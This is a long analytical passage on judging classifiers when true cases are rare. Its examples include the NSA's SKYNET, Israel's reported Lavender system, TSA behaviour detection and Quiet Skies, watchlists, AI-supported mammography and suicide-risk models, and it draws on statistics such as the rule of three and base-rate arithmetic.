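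Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and had received his recorded messages. The Committee to Protect Journalists objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism (CPJ, 2015). Letters from bin Laden's compound support Zaidan's account. In one from 2010, bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and warned his deputies not to get involved in the details of running it. In another, he worried that someone might be tracking journalists, especially Zaidan, to find the people they met.

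Zaidan also had a number on a US terrorism watch list, which suggests that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The team presented him as an example of what the program could find. If officials had opened the file because of his contacts and journeys, the score and the file rested on the same evidence and did not corroborate each other. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan pointed out that he published his interviews and lived openly in Islamabad, where anyone with an objection could find him. He feared that the label would put his life at risk.

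### Leads for analysts or a kill list

Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment was "ridiculously optimistic". His harshest comment applied only if the agency had tested the classifier on its training records. The agency avoided this for the couriers by holding each one out of training when testing on it. The slides are less clear about the 100,000 random phones. If the forest was trained to classify the same phones as innocent that were later used to measure its false alarm rate, the rate on new phones would be higher.

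Ball also objected that the couriers came from one connected group while the random phones were scattered across the country, which would make links between couriers stand out artificially. This objection matters only if the team calculated social features from the sample instead of from each phone's full records. His wider point, that a classifier trained on one cluster will miss terrorists who behave differently, holds either way. Ball was milder in comments to SC Magazine, calling random forests a good method but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

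Grothoff and Porup went further and suggested that the program's errors may have led to thousands of deaths. Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, replied that the slides describe preliminary research and contain no evidence of a kill list. He also argued that killing couriers would make little sense, because they are useful to the agency for leading it to other people, as when the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one.

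The documents support Robbins on how the output was meant to be used. A second set of slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier models as one tool among many, alongside searches for frequent SIM changes, phones that only receive calls, and overnight trips. It also calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. Just Security likewise said it was more likely that analysts combined such results with other intelligence, which would still let errors influence a decision to strike. Michael Hayden, a former NSA and CIA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark shows that call records contributed to strikes, but it doesn't connect any death to SKYNET.

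Robbins was less persuasive about Zaidan, whom he counted as a success because the program was looking for people closely linked to al-Qaeda who travelled and carried messages. That changes the definition of a true case. The alarm was correct if a true case is anyone whose movements might lead to bin Laden, but false, on all the public evidence, if it is a courier working for al-Qaeda. The team's own slide labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda.

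### What Lavender's 90 per cent measured

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the magazine, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 and at its peak had marked about 37,000. The army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding that about 10 per cent of the people marked had been marked in error. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, discussed the reported use of the system as a possible explanation for the number of civilian deaths.

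The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools that help analysts bring together intelligence from different sources, and said analysts must examine each person independently. If the denial is accurate, the 90 per cent figure does not describe any system the army used to select people.

If the report is accurate, the figure is a precision, because the sample came from people the system had marked. A precision of 90 per cent is more plausible here than it would be for SKYNET. Suppose that 40,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people belonged to armed groups, a base rate of about 1 in 58. If the system marked 37,000 people, 3,700 of them wrongly, its likelihood ratio would have to be about 500, a little less than twice that of SKYNET's 0.18 per cent classifier.

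The reliability of the 90 per cent figure depends on how the army checked the sample. If the checkers relied on the same phone records and contacts as Lavender, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. They also needed a definition of a militant. The magazine's sources said the training data had included civil defence workers, and that the system sometimes marked police officers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants. A checker who counted everyone employed by the Hamas government as a militant would find far fewer errors than one who counted only fighters.

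The sources said that the number of people marked changed as the army moved the threshold. Lowering it adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a precision measured at a high threshold overstates the precision of the longer list. The 90 per cent figure would also cover only the people marked, not the family members and neighbours who died in strikes on them.

### Behaviour detection at airports

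People can apply behavioural signatures without a computer. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed officers at airports to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA searched and talked to passengers whose behaviour scored enough points, and referred those who then passed a second threshold to a police officer. By 2012 the programme, known as SPOT, had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

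GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) found no evidence that screening airline passengers by their behaviour worked. Four reviews covering more than 400 studies had concluded that people who judge from behaviour whether someone is lying are right about 54 per cent of the time. If that rate is the same for liars and honest people, the likelihood ratio is 54/46, or about 1.2. In the running example, an observer's suspicion would then raise the chance that a passenger is a true case from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000.

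At the 49 airports GAO analysed, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers over two years. They passed 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of the original group. Even these were not true cases of what the programme was looking for, since the recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, drugs and false documents, but not terrorism. The TSA said that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for possible links to terrorism, but that it rarely if ever learned the results.

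A 2011 study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, seemed much more favourable. It found SPOT 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. However, officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. The scoring also favoured SPOT. Passengers chosen for their behaviour already had enough points to cross the first threshold when the search began, while those chosen at random had few or none. Passengers chosen for their behaviour therefore needed fewer additional points to be referred to the police, and only people who were referred could be arrested. As with SKYNET's tasked phones, the earlier suspicion helped produce the outcome that seemed to confirm it.

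GAO also described a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questioning, but the difference disappeared when researchers compared them with people of similar physical appearance. The researchers concluded that the initial result was due more to profiling than to behaviour. The sample was small, but this is the right comparison for testing whether a signature adds anything to what an officer sees at first glance.

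The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding and called its analysis of the behavioural signs misleading. GAO answered that it had repeated the original analysis with the same methods and obtained much the same result, with some signs related to outcomes such as arrests or false documents. It objected mainly that the data were too unreliable to show whether the signs could identify threats. The studies of deception are stronger evidence against the programme, although they tested whether people can spot lies, which may be easier or harder than spotting someone planning an attack.

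### What is known about current military systems

Much less is public about the military AI in use today. The Pentagon's Project Maven started in 2017 as software for finding objects such as vehicles in drone video. An error rate for that task would not apply to judgements about what a driver intends.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! in 2026 that AI tools help staff sift through data in seconds and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. He gave no error rates in those remarks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the models are so inaccurate that speed is a cover for indiscriminate targeting. Her comments appear in AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, whose account of the military's use of AI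 relies on unnamed sources. Judging her claim would require the error rate for each task, because a model that summarises reports can fail in very different ways from one that proposes people to attack.

Evidence that AI was used in a campaign does not show that it caused a particular mistake. On 28 February 2026, American forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Much of the coverage focused on whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude had selected the school. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that a series of human choices over many years caused the strike. If Baker is right, the strike is not evidence about the error rate of any language model.

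## What can be shown about a classifier with few or no true cases

The owner of a classifier can test it on people already known to be true cases or not. Most of them should not be true cases, so that the owner can measure the false positive rate. To measure sensitivity, the owner also needs true cases that the developer did not use to build the classifier. Both groups have to resemble the people the classifier will screen. When true cases are rare, the owner seldom has enough people in either group to support a claim of 95 per cent.

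### How large a clean test has to be

A classifier that screens n people who are not true cases and flags none of them may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The upper limit on the rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

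A test on 10,000 people with no false alarms is therefore still consistent with a false positive rate of 3 in 10,000. In the running example, that rate would produce 300 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, a precision of at most 25 per cent. A precision of 95 per cent required a false positive rate of about 1 in 192,000. To show that the classifier meets it, the owner would have to test about 575,000 people, three times 192,000, without a false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 910,000, and two raise it to 1.2 million.

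| Base rate | Clean results needed to support 50% precision | Clean results needed to support 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 575,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 58 million |

Many good classifiers would fail such a test. A classifier with an actual false alarm rate of 1 in a million, five times better than necessary, would still have a 44 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm among 575,000 people.

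The trials must also be independent of one another. Half a million photographs of 1,000 volunteers are closer to 1,000 independent trials than to half a million, because someone who resembles a wanted man will resemble him in every picture. A random sample of the population can also include true cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 575,000 people would include about 57, so someone has to investigate every alarm before calling it false. The NSA did not do this when it tested SKYNET.

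The owner can instead measure precision directly by investigating alarms. If 59 alarms in a row prove true, the owner can conclude with the same level of confidence that precision is at least 95 per cent. The classifier would still have to screen about 600,000 people to produce those alarms, but investigators would need to check only 59 of them. Police who check face matches on the spot can use this method, but it won't work for an agency that never learns whether its suspects were terrorists.

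### How little a few true cases reveal

The same arithmetic applies to misses. A classifier that finds all three true cases in a test may have a sensitivity as low as 37 per cent. Finding ten out of ten shows only that sensitivity is at least 74 per cent. It takes 59 true cases without a miss to support a claim of at least 95 per cent sensitivity, and 299 to support 99 per cent. With no true cases, sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

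This uncertainty has a limited effect on precision. At a false positive rate of 1 in 192,000, lowering sensitivity from 99 to 37 per cent lowers precision from 95 to 88 per cent. It matters far more to anyone who relies on the absence of an alarm, because at 37 per cent sensitivity the classifier would miss 63 of the 100 true cases.

Statisticians can sometimes stretch a small test. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review methods that use moderately high values to estimate how often much higher ones occur. Suppose k of the n innocent people tested score above some high value u. For a score x above u, the estimate is

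share of innocent people above x = (k / n) × (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ describes the spread of the scores above u, and γ describes how slowly they thin out. When γ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 innocent people score above 60 on an open-ended scale, σ is 5, and the threshold is 95. About 1 innocent person in 110,000 will score above the threshold if γ is 0, and about 1 in 8,000 will if γ is 0.2. With 90 per cent sensitivity, precision in the running example is 91 per cent if γ is 0 and 42 per cent if it is 0.2. A hundred scores are too few to distinguish these values of γ reliably, because the standard error of γ is about 0.1. Engelke and colleagues note that any guarantee about a region without data depends on added assumptions. The formula also doesn't account for a mislabelled file or a suspect's twin, which can produce a very high score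 that isn't part of the smooth tail of ordinary scores.

### Why an excellent curve can hide poor precision

Developers often summarise a test with a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on the base rate. Suppose a classifier's scores form two equally wide bell curves, one for true cases and one for everyone else, with an AUC of 0.98. At the threshold that catches half of the true cases, it also flags 0.18 per cent of everyone else. Its alarms would be correct 99.6 per cent of the time if half the population were true cases, but less than 3 per cent of the time if only 1 in 10,000 were.

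The plot makes this hard to see. In the running example, a useful false positive rate is around 1 in 100,000. If the horizontal axis is ten centimetres long, all lower rates fall within a thousandth of a millimetre of its left end.

In 2015 Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier argued for plotting precision against sensitivity (recall) when true cases are scarce. Their simulations showed that the ROC curve stays the same when the share of true cases falls, while the precision-recall curve drops. Many researchers took this to mean that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure for rare events.

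Matthew McDermott and colleagues disputed that in 2024. They showed that the AUC weights all ranking mistakes equally, while the area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to mistakes among high scores. The better measure depends on how people will use the scores, not on rarity alone. They also warned that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups in which true cases are more common, at the expense of other groups.

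Extra weight on the highest scores is an advantage for a search that acts only on those scores. But both areas average over thresholds that nobody will use. A precision-recall curve drawn from a test in which half the cases are true gives the precision at that base rate only. An operator learns more from the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold in use, each with its margin of error, and from the precision they imply at the actual base rate.

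Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, raised a different complaint. Developers often pick the threshold that maximises a summary measure such as the F1-score, which combines precision and sensitivity. As events become rarer, that threshold drifts towards an extreme, where the classifier flags nobody or everybody. The paper proposes measures that avoid this, of which the simplest is

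sensitivity / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the institution minds false alarms. In simulations with event rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, such measures gave stable thresholds and ranked models consistently.

The measure is stable because it leaves out the base rate, so it cannot show whether alarms are usually right. In the running example, a classifier with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate has a precision of 1 per cent, while one with 90 per cent sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 90 per cent. With α at 0.5, the measure ranks the first classifier higher, even though almost all of its alarms are false. It ranks the second higher only when α exceeds about 0.91.

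There is also a case for letting the threshold move. If the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm are fixed, an institution should demand stronger evidence as true cases become rarer. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this, but replies that in some fields a miss does more harm roughly in proportion to how rare true cases are. That may be true for a regulator watching very safe loans. It is hard to believe for terrorism, because an attack doesn't kill proportionally more people when attackers are rarer.

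### Estimating how rare something is

The base rate often comes from a classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million weekly users, those rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly because such conversations are so rare.

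The reason lies in what a detector counts:

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a detector with 80 per cent sensitivity flags 0.07 per cent of users. If its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, the true share is 0.075 per cent, or 600,000 people. If the rate is 5 in 10,000, the true share is 0.025 per cent, or 200,000 people. At 7 in 10,000, there might be no true cases. Lower sensitivity raises the estimate. If the detector catches only 40 per cent of true cases and its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, the true number is about 1.2 million. To measure a false positive rate precisely enough to distinguish these possibilities, most laboratories would need experts to read a very large number of ordinary conversations.

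### Outcomes that nobody sees

Most organisations investigate only the cases their classifier flags. The classifier in the first section raised 90 true alarms and missed 10 true cases. Investigators who look only at the alarms will find the 90 but not the 10, and may conclude that the classifier's sensitivity is 100 per cent. If the developer then retrains it on these results, the only true cases added to the training data are ones it already catches, so it learns nothing about the kind it misses.

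Some actions also remove the evidence that the classifier was wrong. A bank that blocks an honest payment never receives the customer's confirmation that it was genuine. A man barred from flying cannot show that he would have harmed no one on the flight. A military strike on a boat can sink the cargo that would have shown whether the boat was correctly classified.

A random audit of unflagged cases is the most direct remedy, but when true cases are rare it needs a very large sample. Auditors who examine 1,000 of the 989,911 unflagged people have a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 10 misses, and by the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with nearly 3,000 misses. They can do better by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. If nine of the ten misses are among the 10,000 highest unflagged scores, a random audit of 1,000 people from that group has a 61 per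 cent chance of finding at least one, and each miss found represents about ten in the group. The auditors still need a smaller random sample of the low scores, because a true case of an unfamiliar kind might score low.

When acting on a flag hides whether the flag was correct, an organisation can withhold the action in randomly chosen cases. A bank might let through a few of the payments it would normally block and count how many customers dispute. An airport would not do this with a suspected bomber, but it can vary less drastic measures, such as extra questioning, and compare the results.

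Reviewers should see a mixture of flagged and unflagged files, with the flags and scores hidden, so that they cannot simply repeat the classifier's result. The 2011 study of airport behaviour detection lacked this safeguard.

Testers can also plant true cases. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and undercover teams carry mock weapons through checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that such teams had got past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Seventy tests are enough to show that sensitivity to those particular tricks was probably below 12 per cent. Planted cases are harder to make realistic for a "terrorist travel pattern" than for a gun, because testers can copy the shape of a real gun but have to rely on someone's idea of how a terrorist travels.

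All of this requires an organisation to log the score, threshold, classifier version, action and eventual outcome for each case. It also needs to record unresolved cases as unresolved, because counting them as successes would raise the measured precision whenever investigators gave up on a case.

### What the no-fly list can and cannot show

The US terrorist watchlist is built from human nominations rather than by a single classifier, but it has the same problem of missing outcomes. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) explains that intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, accepts or rejects the nominations. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. To be placed on the No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, a person must also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the homeland or a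 US government facility abroad, or of committing a violent attack that they are capable of carrying out.

The government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist. Travellers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security, and GAO found that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist. In 21 of those, officials had mistaken the traveller for someone on it. In the other 268, officials removed the traveller from the list in 88 cases, moved them to a less restrictive part of it in 9, and changed nothing in 171.

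So more than a third of the listed people who complained got some relief. That share is not the list's error rate, because people who know they are innocent may be more likely to complain, and officials sometimes remove a person whose listing was justified but whose circumstances have since changed. The 171 unchanged cases can't be counted as confirmed terrorists either, because reviewers decide whether the suspicion still meets the standard, not what the person would have done.

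Counting encounters with listed people is no better a measure of success. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, 16 times as many as before, because the government had designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations. After such a change, a screening system could appear to find far more terrorists without getting any better at recognising them.

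### Quiet Skies

The TSA started Quiet Skies in 2012 to give extra screening to passengers who were not on the watchlist but whose travel patterns matched its rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program* gives 2018 as the year the program expanded to surveillance on board aircraft. Air marshals took the same flights and noted whether the passengers fidgeted, sweated, trembled or stared.

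In November 2020 an audit by the department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) found that the TSA had not developed goals and measures to show whether the programme worked, so it could not be sure the programme improved security. Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020) adds that software faults in 2017 and 2018 kept people on the list long after the TSA had stopped considering them a risk. Some selected passengers also missed the extra screening because airlines had not marked their boarding passes. An evaluation would therefore have had to separate the people the rules selected from those officers actually screened.

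The TSA accepted the recommendations but denied that it had failed to show a benefit. Its administrator, David Pekoske, pointed out that 58 people monitored between 2014 and 2020 later went on the watchlist as known or suspected terrorists. He argued that a selected traveller was therefore about 30 times as likely as a random passenger to pose a high risk.

If the comparison is sound, the rules did better than random selection. But a thirtyfold increase would still leave the chance that a traveller is a true case small, raising it from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent in the running example. The comparison also has the flaw described above. Air marshals watched the selected travellers and wrote notes about them but did not watch a random group in the same way, so the government had more opportunities to find grounds for suspecting the selected travellers. The outcome measured was another official suspicion,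 not an attack or a conviction. Harper (2025), in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, a statement to a Senate committee, notes that the public version of the audit omits the rules but contains hints of a link with other watchlists. If the rules used such links, some of the 58 may have been people whom the government was already close to listing.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme on 5 June 2025. She said it cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist, and she accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents (The Washington Times, 2025). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the accusation of political use a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).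 The House Oversight Committee (2025) welcomed the closure in a letter and alleged that secret lists had exempted dignitaries, athletes and some journalists. Such exemptions would also spoil an evaluation, because nobody records what exempt passengers do.

The lack of any interceptions is weaker evidence against the programme than it seems. By the rule of three, if there were none in 13 years, the long-run rate could still be as high as almost one every four years, at a cost of about $870 million per interception. Even a perfect programme would have stopped nobody if no unlisted terrorist boarded an American flight in that time.

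Supporters of such programmes can also reply that there are no arrests to count because plotters who expect surveillance are deterred. That is possible, but the public did not learn of Quiet Skies until the Boston Globe revealed it in 2018, and a secret programme can hardly deter people who have never heard of it. Deterrence also leaves evidence. *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007) describes how British forces in Northern Ireland watched side roads near their roadblocks for drivers who turned off. Captured plans, intercepted messages and plotters' testimony can also show that security measures changed someone's mind. An agency that claims deterrence should be able to produce some evidence of this kind, or at least say what would count against the claim.

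### Is terrorism too rare to model?

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that searching a whole population for patterns requires many past examples, which marketing companies have and terrorism investigators do not. They distinguished this from following links from a known suspect, using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as their main example. The CIA already knew of two of the hijackers, one of whom was listed in the San Diego phone book. Others shared addresses, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number with those two or with each other, so ordinary detective work might have exposed much of the plot.

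In Senate testimony, Harper (2007) added that the many false alarms would expose law-abiding people to investigation for lawful behaviour. In a written answer to the committee, Harper (2007) said that secrecy made it hard to find out which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. Quiet Skies had provided a test of Harper's argument by 2025, when Harper told the Senate that none of its cases had reached fruition and that because attacks are so few, agencies "have no model of what to look for". Harper prefers measures that work against any attacker, such as passenger inspection and hardened cockpit doors.

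Taipale replied to Jonas and Harper at the 2007 hearing that attacks are rare, but the steps leading to them, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, are more common, and a separate model can learn each one. Taipale added that experts playing terrorists can supply more patterns, drawing on training manuals and past plots. Taipale also thought the contrast between links and patterns was exaggerated, because an analyst may have to search everyone's frequent-flyer numbers to find the one that matches a suspect's.

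That last point narrows the disagreement, since both sides accept searches that start from a known suspect. The argument about preparatory steps is weaker. Suppose a model finds forged identity documents with 90 per cent precision, which a police force could verify on thousands of past forgeries. If 1 forger in 10,000 is preparing an attack, only about 1 alarm in 11,000 identifies an attacker. Several such signs together would be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how often they occur together in terrorists and in other people, and the rate among terrorists is hard to measure because there are so few known cases.

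Harper's argument shows that nobody can establish high precision for such a system, not that the system finds nobody. For a programme that restricts people's freedom, this lack of proof is a serious objection by itself. An unfamiliar threat can also come from outside the group that the classifier scores. *Terrorism threats add to Americans' air travel concerns this holiday season* (O'Connor, 2026) describes FlyDubai Flight 1703, which a pilot allegedly tried to crash on 30 September 2026. Rules about passengers' travel patterns could not have flagged a pilot at the controls.

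### The chance that the system is broken

So far the calculations have assumed that the classifier, the data and the test all work as described. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined that assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses estimates of very unlikely disasters, including the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound:

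P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, nearly all the uncertainty about the risk comes from the possible mistake.

William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken had made a similar point about DNA evidence in 2003. An expert may testify that only one person in a billion shares a profile. But laboratories sometimes mix up or contaminate samples, and then an innocent person appears to match. The likelihood ratio is approximately

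1 / (chance of a coincidental match + chance of a false match through error).

If the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in a billion and the chance of an error is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is about 1,000. In the running example, a person who matches would then have a 9 per cent chance of being a true case. Making the profile a thousand times more distinctive would barely change that figure.

Repeating a test does not overcome this limit if the same fault affects every repetition. Earlier, three independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 99 each brought precision to about 99 per cent. Now suppose that 1 person in 1,000, guilty or innocent, has a corrupted record that makes every test positive. The probability of guilt is then about 9 per cent after three positive results and 3.5 per cent after 100. It falls because sound tests with 99 per cent sensitivity would probably have missed a guilty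 person at least once in 100 attempts. Beyond a certain point, more unanimous results should therefore make an investigator suspect the procedure. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues analysed this effect in *Too Good to Be True* (2016), with examples including witnesses at identity parades.

The limit depends on the actual rate of failures, and a critic who assumes a high rate without evidence for it can dismiss any evidence. A field test that counts every false alarm, whatever its cause, already includes those caused by data errors. The Metropolitan Police's rate of about 1 false alarm in 300,000 faces shows that a complete system can produce very few false alarms from all causes combined. A rate calculated from a model's scores, or from a clean set of test photographs, leaves out errors such as a clerk attaching the wrong name to a file. If that error happens to 1 person in 10,000 and sets off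 an alarm, precision in the running example cannot exceed about 50 per cent, however good the classifier is.

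## When a low share of true alarms is acceptable

A system can be worth using even if only half of its alarms, or one in a hundred, are true. Whether it is depends on what people do about an alarm and what happens if they ignore a true case.

Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, F the harm from acting on a false alarm, and M the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting does harm of (1 − p) × F on average, and ignoring the alarm does harm of p × M. Acting is the better choice when

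p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

A bank that phones a customer about an odd payment might spend €1 on the call and save €200 if the payment is fraudulent. It should call whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.5 per cent. The alarms in the first section were right 0.9 per cent of the time, so a bank with similar alarms should call every flagged customer, even though more than 99 calls in 100 will be about genuine payments.

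Stopping someone's benefit does more harm. If a wrongful suspension costs an entitled family the equivalent of £500 and a correct one saves £1,000, the agency should suspend only when the claim has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being invalid.

For a lethal strike, the required probability depends on how much worse it is to kill an innocent person than to let a true case go. Someone who thinks it ten times worse needs a probability of 91 per cent, and someone who thinks it 99 times worse needs 99 per cent. The "95 per cent" on the operator's screen, even if accurate, is enough only for someone who puts the ratio at 19 or less. Expected harm to bystanders raises the required probability further, because they die whether or not the alarm is right. If F is the harm of killing an innocent person, M the harm of letting a true case go, and B the expected harm to bystanders, the required probability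 is (F + B) / (F + M). Once B is as large as M, no degree of certainty justifies the strike. Many people would reject any such calculation about killing, and the law of war, with its presumption of civilian status, does not use it. The formula can still help work out what a given level of certainty implies about the value someone places on an innocent life.

M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If the bank's calls stop only half of the frauds, M falls to €100 and the required probability rises to about 1 per cent, so the average alarm no longer justifies a call. The rule also applies to each alarm separately. Alarms that are right 0.9 per cent of the time on average may include low-scoring ones that are right 0.2 per cent of the time, and the bank should not call those customers.

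It also matters who is harmed by each kind of error. Missed cases usually harm the operator, while false alarms harm strangers. An operator that considers only the harm to itself will act on alarms that are too weak.

### What a second check has to add

An organisation can respond mildly to a weak alarm and use that response to decide whether stronger action is justified. In the first section's example, 90 alarms were true and 9,999 were false, so the odds that an alarm was true were 1 to 111. If suspending a benefit requires a probability of 1 in 3, a second check would need a likelihood ratio of about 56 to justify it. Reaching 95 per cent would require a ratio of about 2,100. Only a check that draws on new information is likely to achieve ratios this high. Each stage also misses some true cases. If two stages each catch 90 per cent and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 81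 per cent.

Breast cancer screening shows that a staged search can work well at low precision. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening in 2021 and 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, but they decided which women to recall for further tests.

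| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Seven in ten of the women recalled in the AI group did not have cancer. That is acceptable because a recall leads to more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which provide evidence that a mammogram cannot, and nobody starts treatment based on the recall alone. Both groups had about 770 false alarms, but radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group.

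The trial did not measure deaths. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. The final results, published in 2026, partly address the concern that the software was finding only harmless cancers. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings fell slightly, which would not be expected if that were true, but the drop was small enough that chance could explain it.

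### The dispute over suicide prediction

In 2019, Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models that predict suicide attempts or deaths from health records and similar data. Most had good overall accuracy, but for deaths, precision was 1 per cent or lower in most models. The reviewers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

Gregory Simon, Susan Shortreed and Yates Coley replied that such a precision can be good enough when the response is not burdensome. Precision also depends on which outcome is predicted. In an earlier study by Simon's group, 0.26 per cent of the highest-risk patients at mental health visits died by suicide within 90 days, but 5.4 per cent attempted it. In 2021, Eric Ross and colleagues estimated that follow-up calls would be worth their cost if about 0.8 per cent of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and a course of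 therapy if about 1.7 per cent would. Some models meet those thresholds, but none is nearly precise enough to justify confining someone to hospital.

These calculations assume that the mild response helps, and a large trial led by Simon has cast doubt on that. The researchers offered outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts either outreach from a care manager or a brief online course in coping skills. Over 18 months, self-harm was about as common among those offered outreach as under usual care, but more common among those offered the course (3.9 per cent, against 3.1 per cent with usual care). If the response prevents nothing, M is zero and no alarm justifies it, however accurate the model. This is a stronger objection than low precision, though it applies to those two programmes and not to every kind of help.

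Missed cases are a separate problem. A 2025 review by Matthew Spittal and colleagues found that machine learning models had given a low-risk rating to more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. A clinic can reasonably use a model to offer more help to the people it flags, but withdrawing help from the rest would be dangerous.

### Screening air passengers in Germany

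Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office compares airline booking data with police databases and with patterns meant to pick out unknown terrorists and serious criminals. heise online's *BKA* gives the 2024 results, which come from a government answer to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
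|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | |
| Database hits | 207,409 | 0.13% |
| Pattern hits | 6,831 | 0.004% of passengers |
| Hits passed on to border police, customs and others | 89,982 | 42% of all hits |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1.7% |

Dividing arrests by passengers gives about 1 in 100,000, which mainly reflects how few wanted people fly. Dividing arrests by the cases passed on gives 1.7 per cent, but that isn't the precision, because many of the searches weren't meant to end in an arrest. Officers also recorded finding out where someone lived in 2,233 cases, open or covert surveillance in 6,271, and refusal of entry in 397. With the arrests, that makes about 10,400 results, or 12 per cent of the cases passed on. Another 67,059 of the cases passed on concerned objects that police were looking for, and nobody evaluated their outcomes. Without those, the share with a recorded result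 is 45 per cent.

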